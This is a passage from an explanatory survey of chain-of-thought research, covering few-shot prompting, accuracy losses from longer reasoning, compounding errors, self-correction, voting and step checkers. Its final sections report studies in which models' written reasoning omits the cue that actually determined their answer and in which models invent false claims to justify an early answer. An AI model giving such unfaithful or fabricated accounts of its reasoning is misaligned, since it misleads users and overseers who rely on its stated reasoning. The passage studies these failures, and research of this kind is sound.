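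Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, using more models, of up to 72 billion weights. They found that common scoring programs took the last number in a response as the answer, so they often missed answers that models had put in a box, as instructed. Correcting this raised zero-shot scores above few-shot ones. Examples had seemed to help largely because they taught models the expected format.

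When answers were scored correctly, including eight worked solutions in the prompt rarely helped the stronger models, regardless of which of seven methods was used to choose the solutions. Weak or old models, such as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, still gained clearly. Solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max worked better than ordinary ones, but seldom better than giving no examples.

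The two studies explain the lack of benefit differently. When Cheng and colleagues replaced half the tokens in the examples with "XXX", most of the models they tested did about as well, so they concluded that strong models tend to ignore the examples. Mathstral lost ten points, so it cannot have ignored them. One possible reason for the difference is that Cheng and colleagues also told the model in every prompt to reason step by step and where to put the answer, which left less for the examples to change.

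Both studies tested only mathematics problems on models from 2024 or earlier, and Pushkin and colleagues' models were small. The results are a good reason to include a zero-shot prompt in any comparison, but they don't establish how much worked solutions help or harm the frontier models of late 2026.

### Rules that are hard to put into words

People sometimes do worse when they stop to think, for example when they describe a face before trying to recognise it. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used this to predict which tasks models would do worse on when they wrote out steps. They tested language models, and models that also take images, on six tasks from psychology that people do worse on when they deliberate.

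Writing out steps lowered models' performance on three kinds of task: implicit statistical learning (picking up a regularity from examples without being able to state it), visual recognition, and learning categories that have exceptions. The prediction that steps would hurt models where deliberation hurts people failed for the other three tasks, so human difficulties are only a rough guide. That isn't surprising, since a model can process far more text at once than a person can keep in mind.

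*The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, of 16 models on nearly 8,600 problems from nine datasets in which the model has to infer a rule from examples. For instance, it might see three lists of numbers, each with a transformed version, and have to transform a fourth in the same way. The examples contained no reasoning. Direct answers were right 5.1 percentage points more often than answers after a chain of thought, a relative improvement of about 20%. In the two datasets where the researchers varied the number of examples from 3 to 15, the gap grew with the number of examples.

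They tested two causes. The first was the distance that reasoning puts between the examples and the answer, which might weaken the pattern matching that in-context learning relies on. To measure this effect without any reasoning, they had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. It rose considerably when they moved a model's reasoning ahead of the examples and asked for a direct answer.

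Distance cannot be the only cause, because on two datasets reciting irrelevant text did less harm than reasoning about the problem. The second cause was that models were bad at stating the rule. On two datasets with known rules, they were better at applying a given rule than at working it out. On one of these, a small artificial language, they both stated and applied the rule correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet 16.7% of their answers after a chain of thought were right. Some correct answers must therefore have come from a pattern the model had picked up but described wrongly.

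Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model asked to reason draws on both its stated rule and the implicit pattern matching behind its direct answers. A wrong stated rule can override a correct implicit one. Lepori and colleagues' experiment with words on a grid, described earlier, partly fits this account, because one of the Gemini models they tested sometimes did much better when they removed its written reasoning.

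Reasoning models can propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another, but in early 2025 this brought little benefit. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% on three of the datasets, while the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 got 26.5% with direct answers. Across the comparison, reasoning models generated about 40 times as many tokens.

That limit on inferring rules from examples no longer applies to the best reasoning models. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to one of the nine datasets, the coloured-grid puzzles mentioned earlier. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. There is no matching score for direct answers, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from written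 steps.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

For reasoning models, the choice is usually how long to reason. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the chain at first and then falls. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. In the controlled condition, they varied length by asking for a certain amount of reasoning or turning it off. In the natural condition, they collected five responses to each question and sorted them by length.

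In the simplest task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange and must answer how many fruits you have. Irrelevant statements about probabilities or fragments of computer code come before the question, and the answer is always 2. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. In the controlled condition, its accuracy fell with longer reasoning, to between 85% and 90% on the probability version and about 80% on the code version. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was stable on the probability version and improved on the code version. In the natural condition, on problems with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% with its shortest responses to 30% with its longest.

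The written reasoning suggests that the models tend to use everything in the prompt. It often mentions the simple answer, then returns to the irrelevant details. A question that resembles a famous problem can also mislead them. One question mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Some models treated it as the birthday problem and began a complicated calculation, although the answer is 1. Adding distractions made o3 more accurate on such questions, probably because the famous problem became harder to recognise.

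In another task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer without examples, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict grades less well. When it was given 16 examples of real students and their grades, study time remained important to its predictions however long it reasoned. The examples helped by giving the model evidence about which facts mattered, which longer reasoning did not provide.

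The natural condition is weaker evidence that length itself does harm, because a model may write a long response when it has already gone wrong and is trying to recover. In the longest responses to logic puzzles with many clues, for example, models kept testing possibilities and doubting earlier deductions, while in the shortest they worked through the clues in order. Accuracy on these puzzles fell with length in the natural condition, but the controlled results were mixed. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the fruit questions fell steeply only in the natural condition. Claude's errors on those questions are better evidence, because they increased when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

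On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. The drop in accuracy on other tasks seems to depend on distracting material. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) sorted responses by length in the same way. Without distractions, longer responses were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on two others. When the prompt contained misleading passages, longer responses were less accurate on every benchmark for every model. Here too, length might not fully explain the errors, because the distractions also made responses longer.

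The effect also varies between kinds of commonsense question. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended reasoning helped models work out what a speaker meant but hurt on some trick questions about physics and wording, where the first answer was sometimes right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that, on questions about what other people believe, models failed more often when they reasoned longer, and limiting the length of their reasoning reduced these failures. Models also tended to start from the listed answers and look for a justification. Having them reason first and only then match their conclusion to an option countered this.

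### Do steps work only near the training data?

A more general objection is that a chain of thought copies the form of reasoning and works only on problems similar to those in training. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University argued this in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, they trained a model from scratch on simple changes to strings of letters, such as moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet or turning APPLE into EAPPL. They then varied one aspect of the test at a time.

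The model failed on transformations it had not learned. After training on four-letter words, it failed on words of three or five letters, sometimes adding or removing letters to fit the usual pattern. Meaningless extra tokens in the input also disrupted it. The researchers called chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" that disappears when test problems differ from the training data.

One advantage of Zhao and colleagues' experiment is that they knew exactly what the model had seen, which is almost impossible with a commercial model. But training only on four-letter words doesn't show a model how the rule applies to five-letter words. Feng and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on arithmetic expressions with 1 to 15 operations, and it still did well on expressions with 16 to 18. The tasks differ, but a likely reason is that the varied lengths in training helped the model learn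 a procedure that works at any length. Zhao and colleagues' result may therefore be better evidence about narrow training data than about written steps.

Large models have much broader training, and moderate changes such as an unfamiliar style lower their accuracy without causing the collapse seen in the model trained on letters. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) rewrote 900 problems in six emotional tones, keeping the numbers and relationships the same. For example, an angry student might complain about a teacher before asking what grade they need to pass. Across 18 models, from 1 billion weights to frontier scale, the emotional versions lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 points, and chain-of-thought prompting did not remove the effect. Neutral paraphrases did not lower accuracy, and translating the emotional versions back into neutral language recovered most of the loss.

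Zhao and colleagues also described a commercial Gemini model that was asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year. It reasoned correctly that 1776 was a leap year, then concluded that it was a normal year. When The Decoder tried the question, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered it correctly. One question is weak evidence either way, but research problems are a harder test because nobody could have put their solutions in the training data. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a kind of algorithm researchers had sought for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), they credited its main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra.

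Such successes are hard to reconcile with the claim that written reasoning breaks down under moderate changes from the training data. Someone could defend the claim by saying that the algorithm recombines ideas from the training data, but most human mathematics also recombines known ideas. And if any new combination of known ideas counts as close to the training data, the claim no longer predicts which problems a model will fail to solve. The successes don't show how often models fail on unfamiliar problems, though, and a model that solves an open problem can still fail on an oddly worded question.

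## How a wrong step spreads through a chain, and how it is caught

Every step that a model writes is another chance to make a mistake, and later steps build on it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued since at least 2023 that this makes models that write one token at a time fundamentally unreliable. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he gives each token a probability *e* of leading outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

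P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

The same formula works for a chain of *n* steps. With an error rate of 1% per step, a chain of 100 steps is right 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps is right 0.004% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to find how many steps a task can have if a model is to complete it with a given chance of success *s*. The answer is ln *s* / ln(1 − *e*).

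| Error rate per step | Chance that 100 steps are all right | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times as long, even though its score on a test of those steps rises by only 0.9 percentage points.

### What the formula leaves out

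Miranda's *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that errors are independent and that a model cannot recover from them. Recovery makes a large difference. If a model makes errors in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, so a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 90% of the time.

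But repairing a fixed share of errors only delays the decline. After 10,000 steps, the same model would succeed about 0.005% of the time. And if the model also wrongly "corrects" 1% of its good steps, about 1.1% of steps end up wrong, slightly more than with no checking.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This assumption suits a task with one exact reference text, but in a chain of thought a model can write "wait, that's wrong" and still reach the right answer. Tokens also differ in importance. Replacing "so" with "therefore" is usually harmless, while a wrong digit may make everything after it wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) therefore separates tokens by how much distant parts of the text depend on them.

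By late 2026, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and GPT-6.2 Astra had supplied the main ideas for the network algorithm described earlier. To have a 50% chance of writing 100,000 tokens successfully, a model must average no more than about one fatal, unrepaired error per 144,000 tokens. Long successes therefore fit the formula only if *e* is extremely small once repairs are counted. It is hard to estimate the exact rate from a published proof, because the failed attempts seldom appear with it.

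The research organisation METR measures reliability over sets of tasks. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimates the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and attributes the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Mistakes in software are also easier to repair because a crash or failed test exposes them.

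### When the error rate changes along the way

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023) attributed failures on long problems to the way transformers solve them, rather than to occasional slips. It argued that transformers often match pieces of calculations from their training without learning a general procedure. Such a model would fail when a problem combines familiar pieces in unfamiliar ways.

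Sinha and colleagues tested the simpler possibility that models know the procedure but cannot keep carrying it out. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied both the numbers and the procedure, so a lack of either could not explain the errors. Qwen3-32B, answering without written steps, was almost always right on the first turn, but the chance that it had made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, that chance would still have been 86% after 15 turns.

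To find out why, they rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. They counted a new mistake only when the model added the next number incorrectly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The more wrong totals the history contained, the more new mistakes the models made. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they still got worse when it did. The likely cause is in-context learning, with a model's own mistakes acting like the false demonstrations discussed earlier.

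Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed accurate even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations: reinforcement learning rewards success instead of a plausible continuation, and the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model can start each turn afresh. Deleting the history also helped ordinary models, but telling them to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem.

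They also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps. Addition is an easy case, since a model can group the numbers in any order. These results are the closest thing to a retest of *Faith and Fate*, and they suggest that much of the early weakness was in execution. They don't show whether models combine unfamiliar operations equally well.

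The length of a task can make even its early steps harder. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Qwen3-8B had to multiply a number by one coefficient, add another, and repeat this with the result. The model got every step of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same 24 steps opened a 48-step task, it got them all right in only 573. A follow-up experiment traced most of the difference to the longer lists of coefficients in the prompt, not to the request for more results. On the repetitive tasks in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length, then suddenly dropped to zero, faster than the formula predicts.

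Time horizons seem to show the opposite. An analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, for every model it covered. Because of this finding, the philosopher Toby Ord withdrew an earlier proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He had proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the risk is constant for each minute a human would need for the task.

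Zhao objects that a curve of success against task length cannot show whether the risk of failure changes from step to step within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% risk of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 20% risk. The average risk at the first step is 10.5%. After ten steps, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining attempts is about 3%, even though the risk within each task never changed. To measure the risk within a task, researchers have to record where each attempt first goes wrong.

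### Defending an early mistake

A model can also make new false statements to justify an earlier one. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. Both models began more than 95% of their answers with "Yes" or "No", before working anything out, and then had to justify that answer, which was often wrong.

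GPT-4 stated that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9,677. When shown their false supporting claims separately, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own and ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own. Missing knowledge therefore cannot explain most of these claims.

The test design makes the models look worse than they were. Every number was prime, and no such senator or route existed, so a model biased towards the wrong first word would fail on almost every question. GPT-4 got only 17% right, far below chance. The follow-up check has a similar weakness. The right response to a false claim is usually "no", so a model biased towards "no" would seem to recognise its mistakes.

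Adding "Let's think step by step" eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced the error rate to at most 10% on the prime questions and 30% on the flight questions. The prompt mostly prevented early commitment to an answer, but the tendency to build on errors largely remained. In about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its reasoning contained a claim it could reject when asked about it separately.

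Reasoning models can commit to a guess early in the chain, even though they write their steps before the answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The model tentatively guessed the year in which a researcher received an honour, then invented details that supported the guess and became more confident in it.

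*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) is the broadest retest on long factual answers, covering open models with up to 32 billion weights. In Qwen3 models, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the previous one was. The risk was 1.08 times as high in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, and 1.71 times as high in the 8-billion-weight model. To reduce the influence of difficult topics, Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. An obscure detail can still make two neighbouring claims wrong without one causing the other.

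Bigger models appear more reliable in the absolute figures, although Chakrabarti concludes the opposite. After a supported claim, the next one was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. Multiplying these rates by each model's increase in risk after an unsupported claim gives about 80% and 50%. On one set of biographies, the share of unsupported claims from Qwen3-32B rose from about 14% at the start of an answer to 45% at the end. The smallest model's share was above 95% throughout, so it had less accuracy to lose.

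### Planting a fault in the chain

Researchers can measure the effect of a mistake by inserting it themselves. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) asked 13 models to finish partial solutions to GSM8K problems, once from a correct beginning and once from a faulty one. They used 100 problems for each of five kinds of fault. The table shows by how many points each kind lowered accuracy.

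| Fault | Ministral 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | Average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 58 | 35 | 7 | 18.0 |
| Changed units | 33 | 7 | 8 | 8.6 |
| False claim attributed to the problem's author | 7 | 17 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Missing steps | 15 | 3 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Irrelevant extra steps | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Only the two smallest models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, lost more than 50 points to wrong arithmetic. The two models with 8 billion parameters lost 29 and 35, GPT-4o-mini lost 25, and the other eight lost at most 8. With 100 problems per fault, a gap of a few points between large models may be due to chance.

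The models sometimes carried an inserted error through to the answer and sometimes corrected it. In one problem, Mark has 42 + 14 buttons and gives half away. When the inserted step gave the sum as 54 instead of 56, GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27. Given a similar error in a problem about money, Gemini 3 Flash labelled it a typo, recalculated and got the right total. The results for changed units are less clear, because the inserted conversions were mathematically correct and many questions did not specify a unit. Some answers counted as errors may be correct but given in seconds where the reference uses minutes.

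In that experiment, the faulty text came from someone else, so a model might have trusted it as part of the user's request. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited chains that the models had written themselves. They tested nine open reasoning models, mainly on 600 competition mathematics problems that every model had already solved. They changed each chain at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, in one of seven ways. Some changes were harmless, such as a correct step from another model. Others added noise, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia, or a mistake, such as a false mathematical fact. Each model then continued the edited chain eight times, and the researchers counted a recovery if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

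Most models recovered almost every time, though the smallest did so less often and early interruptions did more harm. After a false rule about multiplying by nine, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. The strongest models stayed above 99% even when the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with time to reason between them.

The models needed extra text to recover. In eight of the nine models, a wrong step lengthened the rest of the chain by 9% to 32%, and the Wikipedia paragraph lengthened it by 53% to 665%. The remaining model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much after a wrong step. It did the same after a correct step from another model, so the increase seems to have come more from the interruption than from the mistake.

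Accuracy fell most consistently when another model paraphrased the chain so far, even though the paraphrase contained no error. The paraphrases removed expressions of doubt such as "let me check", and the models continued in the same confident style. Sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15% of the text to 8%, and most chains became much shorter. Adding "Wait" after an interruption helped, but mainly when the inserted text was unrelated to the problem. After a wrong step, it raised recovery on logic problems by less than one percentage point.

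Recovery depends far more on the model that continues a chain than on the one that started it. QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1% of cases when it took over from a model with 1.5 billion weights. When the small model continued QwQ-32B's chains, it recovered in 67.1% of cases, hardly more than the 65.3% on its own chains.

### Mistakes a model makes by itself

A planted error is easier to catch than a natural one, partly because it often differs in style from the surrounding text. Von Recum and colleagues also used only problems the models could solve, whereas when a model makes its own mistake, the weakness that caused it may also keep the model from noticing it.

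*TuringSpace* (2026) examines visual puzzles in which a model must act on what it sees on a screen. In the failed attempts it analyses, a wrong belief usually formed in the first few steps, and the model switched to the correct one in only 6.5% of these attempts. Almost all of those switches came after the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved. The figure doesn't measure how often models correct themselves overall, since the analysis excludes attempts that succeeded because of an early correction.

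A model may notice an error and still fail to correct it. *PHRBench* (2026) adds false premises to questions and tracks their effects. In some responses, the model identifies the correct rule and the contradiction but later reasons from the false premise again. This fits the conclusion in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* that reflection during an answer mostly confirms the first result. The same survey cites evidence that training on reflective chains improves first attempts, so learning to check may help even when checking rarely changes the answer.

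Models have become much better at finding errors. Von Recum and colleagues gave several models faulty chains from BIG-Bench Mistake, a benchmark for locating the first wrong step.

| Type of problem | GPT-4 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 17.1% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 82.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 92.0% |
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 64.3% |

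Finding the error was an important bottleneck in self-correction. Earlier research had found that models could often fix an error once told where it was, but also changed right answers to wrong ones when trying to correct themselves without help.

### Voting on answers and on steps

One way to catch a mistake is to solve the problem several times. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method with three steps:

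1. Give the model a chain-of-thought prompt.
2. Sample several chains, picking tokens partly at random so that the chains differ.
3. Ignore the reasoning and choose the most common final answer.

Here are five possible chains for the cafeteria problem, in which 23 apples become 9 after the cafeteria uses 20 and buys 6:

| Chain | Answer |
|---|---|
| 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 |
| 23 + 6 = 29, then 29 − 20 = 9 | 9 |
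| 23 − 20 = 3, forgetting the new apples | 3 |
| 20 − 6 = 14, then 23 − 14 = 9 | 9 |
| 23 − 20 = 4, then 4 + 6 = 10 | 10 |

The answer 9 wins with three votes. Voting helps because correct methods all lead to the same number, while careless mistakes tend to produce different ones. Wang and colleagues report that voting beat single chains on every task with all four models they tested. However, five chains need about five times as much output as one.

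Voting selects the most common answer, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose there are two possible answers and each chain is independently right 60% of the time. The majority of five chains is then right 68% of the time. If each chain is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 32%. If a model misreads the problem about the 4-foot wire the same way in every chain, every chain will answer 24 pieces instead of 8, and voting can't correct the error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* distinguishes errors that vary between chains from shared ones, such as gaps in knowledge, to explain why voting helps with reasoning but not with recalling facts.

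Voting on final answers also becomes useless when almost no chain is right. With an error rate of 1% per step, only one chain in about 23,000 completes 1,000 steps without a mistake. Voting on every step works much better. At least two of three independent votes are wrong only 0.03% of the time, so there is a 74% chance that all 1,000 steps are right, with three times the computation. Sinha and colleagues found that ordinary majority voting barely increased the number of additions a model could do.

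The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is an extreme test because *N* discs take 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies the compounding formula with an error rate of 5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve five discs (31 moves) about 20% of the time and seven discs (127 moves) about 0.15% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that used voting on each move to solve 20 discs, more than a million moves, without error.

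After the first three rounds of votes, the number of undecided moves in that run fell exponentially, so few extra votes were needed. A few moves took unusually many rounds, which suggests that the model was prone to repeat the same mistake on them. To reduce such shared errors, the researchers screened out suspicious responses, a step they call red-flagging. The puzzle is well suited to voting because it divides into small moves with answers that are easy to compare. Steps in a legal argument or a proof rarely correspond so closely from one attempt to the next.

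### Checking the steps

A model can check particular claims without repeating the whole solution. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced chain-of-verification, in which the same model writes a draft, lists questions that would test its claims, answers them, and revises the draft. If the draft contains the claim that 13 × 745 is 9,677, a useful question would be "What is 13 × 745?" The correct answer, 9,685, would expose the mistake.

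The snowballing results suggest that the model should answer these questions without seeing the draft, since models often reject a false claim only when they see it on its own. One version of the method does this by answering each question separately. It needs extra calls to the model for each claim, and it still depends on what the model knows. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that, without outside data, the method may confirm a wrong answer. For example, a model that invented a birthday could give the same date again when asked to check it.

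A trained step checker, often called a process reward model, scores each step of a solution. Developers train it on solutions with a label for every step, which are more expensive to collect than final answers. One simple way to score a whole chain is to multiply its step scores. If the checker gives three steps probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 of being right, the chain scores 0.94. A chain with step scores of 0.99, 0.30 and 0.98 gets 0.29, even if most other chains reach the same final answer. The checker can therefore help reject a common wrong answer, provided it doesn't make the same mistake. Developers can also use the scores as rewards in training, so that a correct answer reached through bad reasoning gets a lower reward. This changes the kind of errors a model makes as well as their number. The review *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) reports that small models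 made different mistakes in mathematics when rewarded for steps than when rewarded for final answers.

Even an accurate checker raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 1% of steps are wrong, and the checker flags 90% of the wrong steps and 1% of the right ones. In 10,000 steps, it flags 90 of the 100 wrong steps but also 99 right ones, so more than half of its warnings are false alarms. A false alarm mostly wastes time if the model only has to try the step again, but if the model has to change the step, those changes could introduce as many errors as they remove.

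## When the stated reasoning hides how the answer was reached

A step checker can find a false step, but it can't show whether the model used that step to reach its answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer, whether or not the reasoning is correct. When PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 to find how many 6-inch pieces could be cut from the 4-foot wire, its reasoning was wrong but apparently faithful, since it answered 24. A correct derivation can be unfaithful if something else in the prompt had already determined the answer.

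Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, illustrate what faithfulness requires with a right triangle whose short sides are 5 and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. If a model writes that the third side is 16 cm but later adds 13 and gets 30, it didn't use the 16 to reach its answer. If the prompt contains a false hint that the perimeter is 32 cm, and the model works through Pythagoras' theorem and then answers 32, the written steps are not the reason for the answer. A faithful chain would have to mention the hint. It has to describe only the causes that mattered, not every calculation in the network.

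Researchers can't identify what caused an answer directly from the model's weights, so they mostly use two indirect tests. In a cue test, they ask a question once plainly and once with a cue, such as a professor's opinion, that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In an editing test, they cut the chain short or change a step. If the answer stays the same whatever the chain contains, the model didn't need the chain.

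A chain can pass an editing test, because changing it changes the answer, and still not disclose what influenced the model. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to write an argument for D, and the model then takes its answer from that argument. Cutting the argument would change the answer, but the text never mentions the professor. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that on analytical and commonsense questions, a chain's influence on the answer and its faithfulness do not always go together. Editing tests are also hard to interpret with reasoning models. If a model keeps its answer after researchers plant a mistake in the chain, it may have ignored the chain, or it may have read the chain and corrected the mistake.

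### Demonstrations whose answer is always "(A)"

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models few-shot prompts in which the answer to every multiple-choice demonstration was "(A)". The models then wrote reasoning that justified "(A)" for the new question as well, according to *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024). According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in the favoured position and never mentioned the order of the options. When the pattern pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

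When the correct answer in every demonstration is "(A)", the demonstrations can mislead the model without its written reasoning showing it. A user who checks the demonstrations one by one finds nothing wrong, because each is correct. But with four options, eight correct answers would all be "(A)" by chance only about once in 65,000 prompts (4⁸), so a model that infers a pattern is responding to real evidence. If the model's reasoning were faithful, it would include this pattern. Instead, the model writes an argument about the subject of the question, which makes a wrong answer look better supported than the letter alone would. Shuffling the options in the demonstrations removes this cue, but fixes like this only work for cues somebody has thought of.

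Chua and colleagues measured nine kinds of cue on GPT-3.5 by comparing how often it chose a particular wrong answer with and without the cue. Three of them worked through the demonstrations:

- A black square stood next to each right answer in the demonstrations and next to a wrong option in the question. Choices of that option rose by 52 percentage points.
- One demonstration gave the wrong answer to the very question that followed, and the prompt warned that labels might be wrong. The rise was 36 points.
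- The task was to judge whether a bet had been worth making, given the odds. In the demonstrations, the outcome always agreed with the odds, but in the question it did not. The rise was 34 points.

The researchers then read 1,040 responses in which GPT-3.5, or a version they had trained further, followed a cue. The reasoning never mentioned most kinds of cue. GPT-3.5 mentioned a user's suggested answer in 4% of cases and an argument planted in the prompt in another 4%.

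Biased reasoning often has no obvious errors. GPT-3.5 normally generated reasoning that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt contained a cue towards another option, it generated reasoning that oil can break down and increase those nutrients. On MMLU, 27% of its responses contained biased reasoning that was logically valid and supported the final answer, so checking those responses for faulty steps would not have revealed the bias.

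Training can reduce the problem. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on prompts that contained a user's suggestion, paired with reasoning the model had written when the suggestion was absent. The effect of such suggestions on new tasks fell from 23 points to 3, and the average effect of eight other cues fell from 43 points to 27. The training makes the model less sensitive to cues but doesn't train it to disclose the ones that still affect its answers.

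### Cutting the chain short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced several tests that edit a model's stated reasoning and ran them on a model with 175 billion parameters. In one test, they cut the reasoning after each sentence and asked the model for an answer at that point. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

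On the easiest science set, the model scored 96% with or without reasoning, so it had little need for a chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the model has settled on a conclusion can still be faithful, although it is not guaranteed to be. On most tasks, larger models relied on their chains less than smaller ones did, probably because they could answer more questions without them.

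### Hints and reasoning models

Reasoning models mention cues more often than models without reasoning training. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested three reasoning models on MMLU questions with various cues and looked only at cases where the model switched to the cued answer. Another model judged whether the chain of thought described the cue's influence; repeating the cue's words was not enough. The table shows how often each reasoning model's chains did so, beside the best result from seven models without reasoning training.

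| Cue | Best ordinary model | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 13% | 47% | 68% | 59% |
| Black squares in the demonstrations | 3% | 17% | 35% | 25% |
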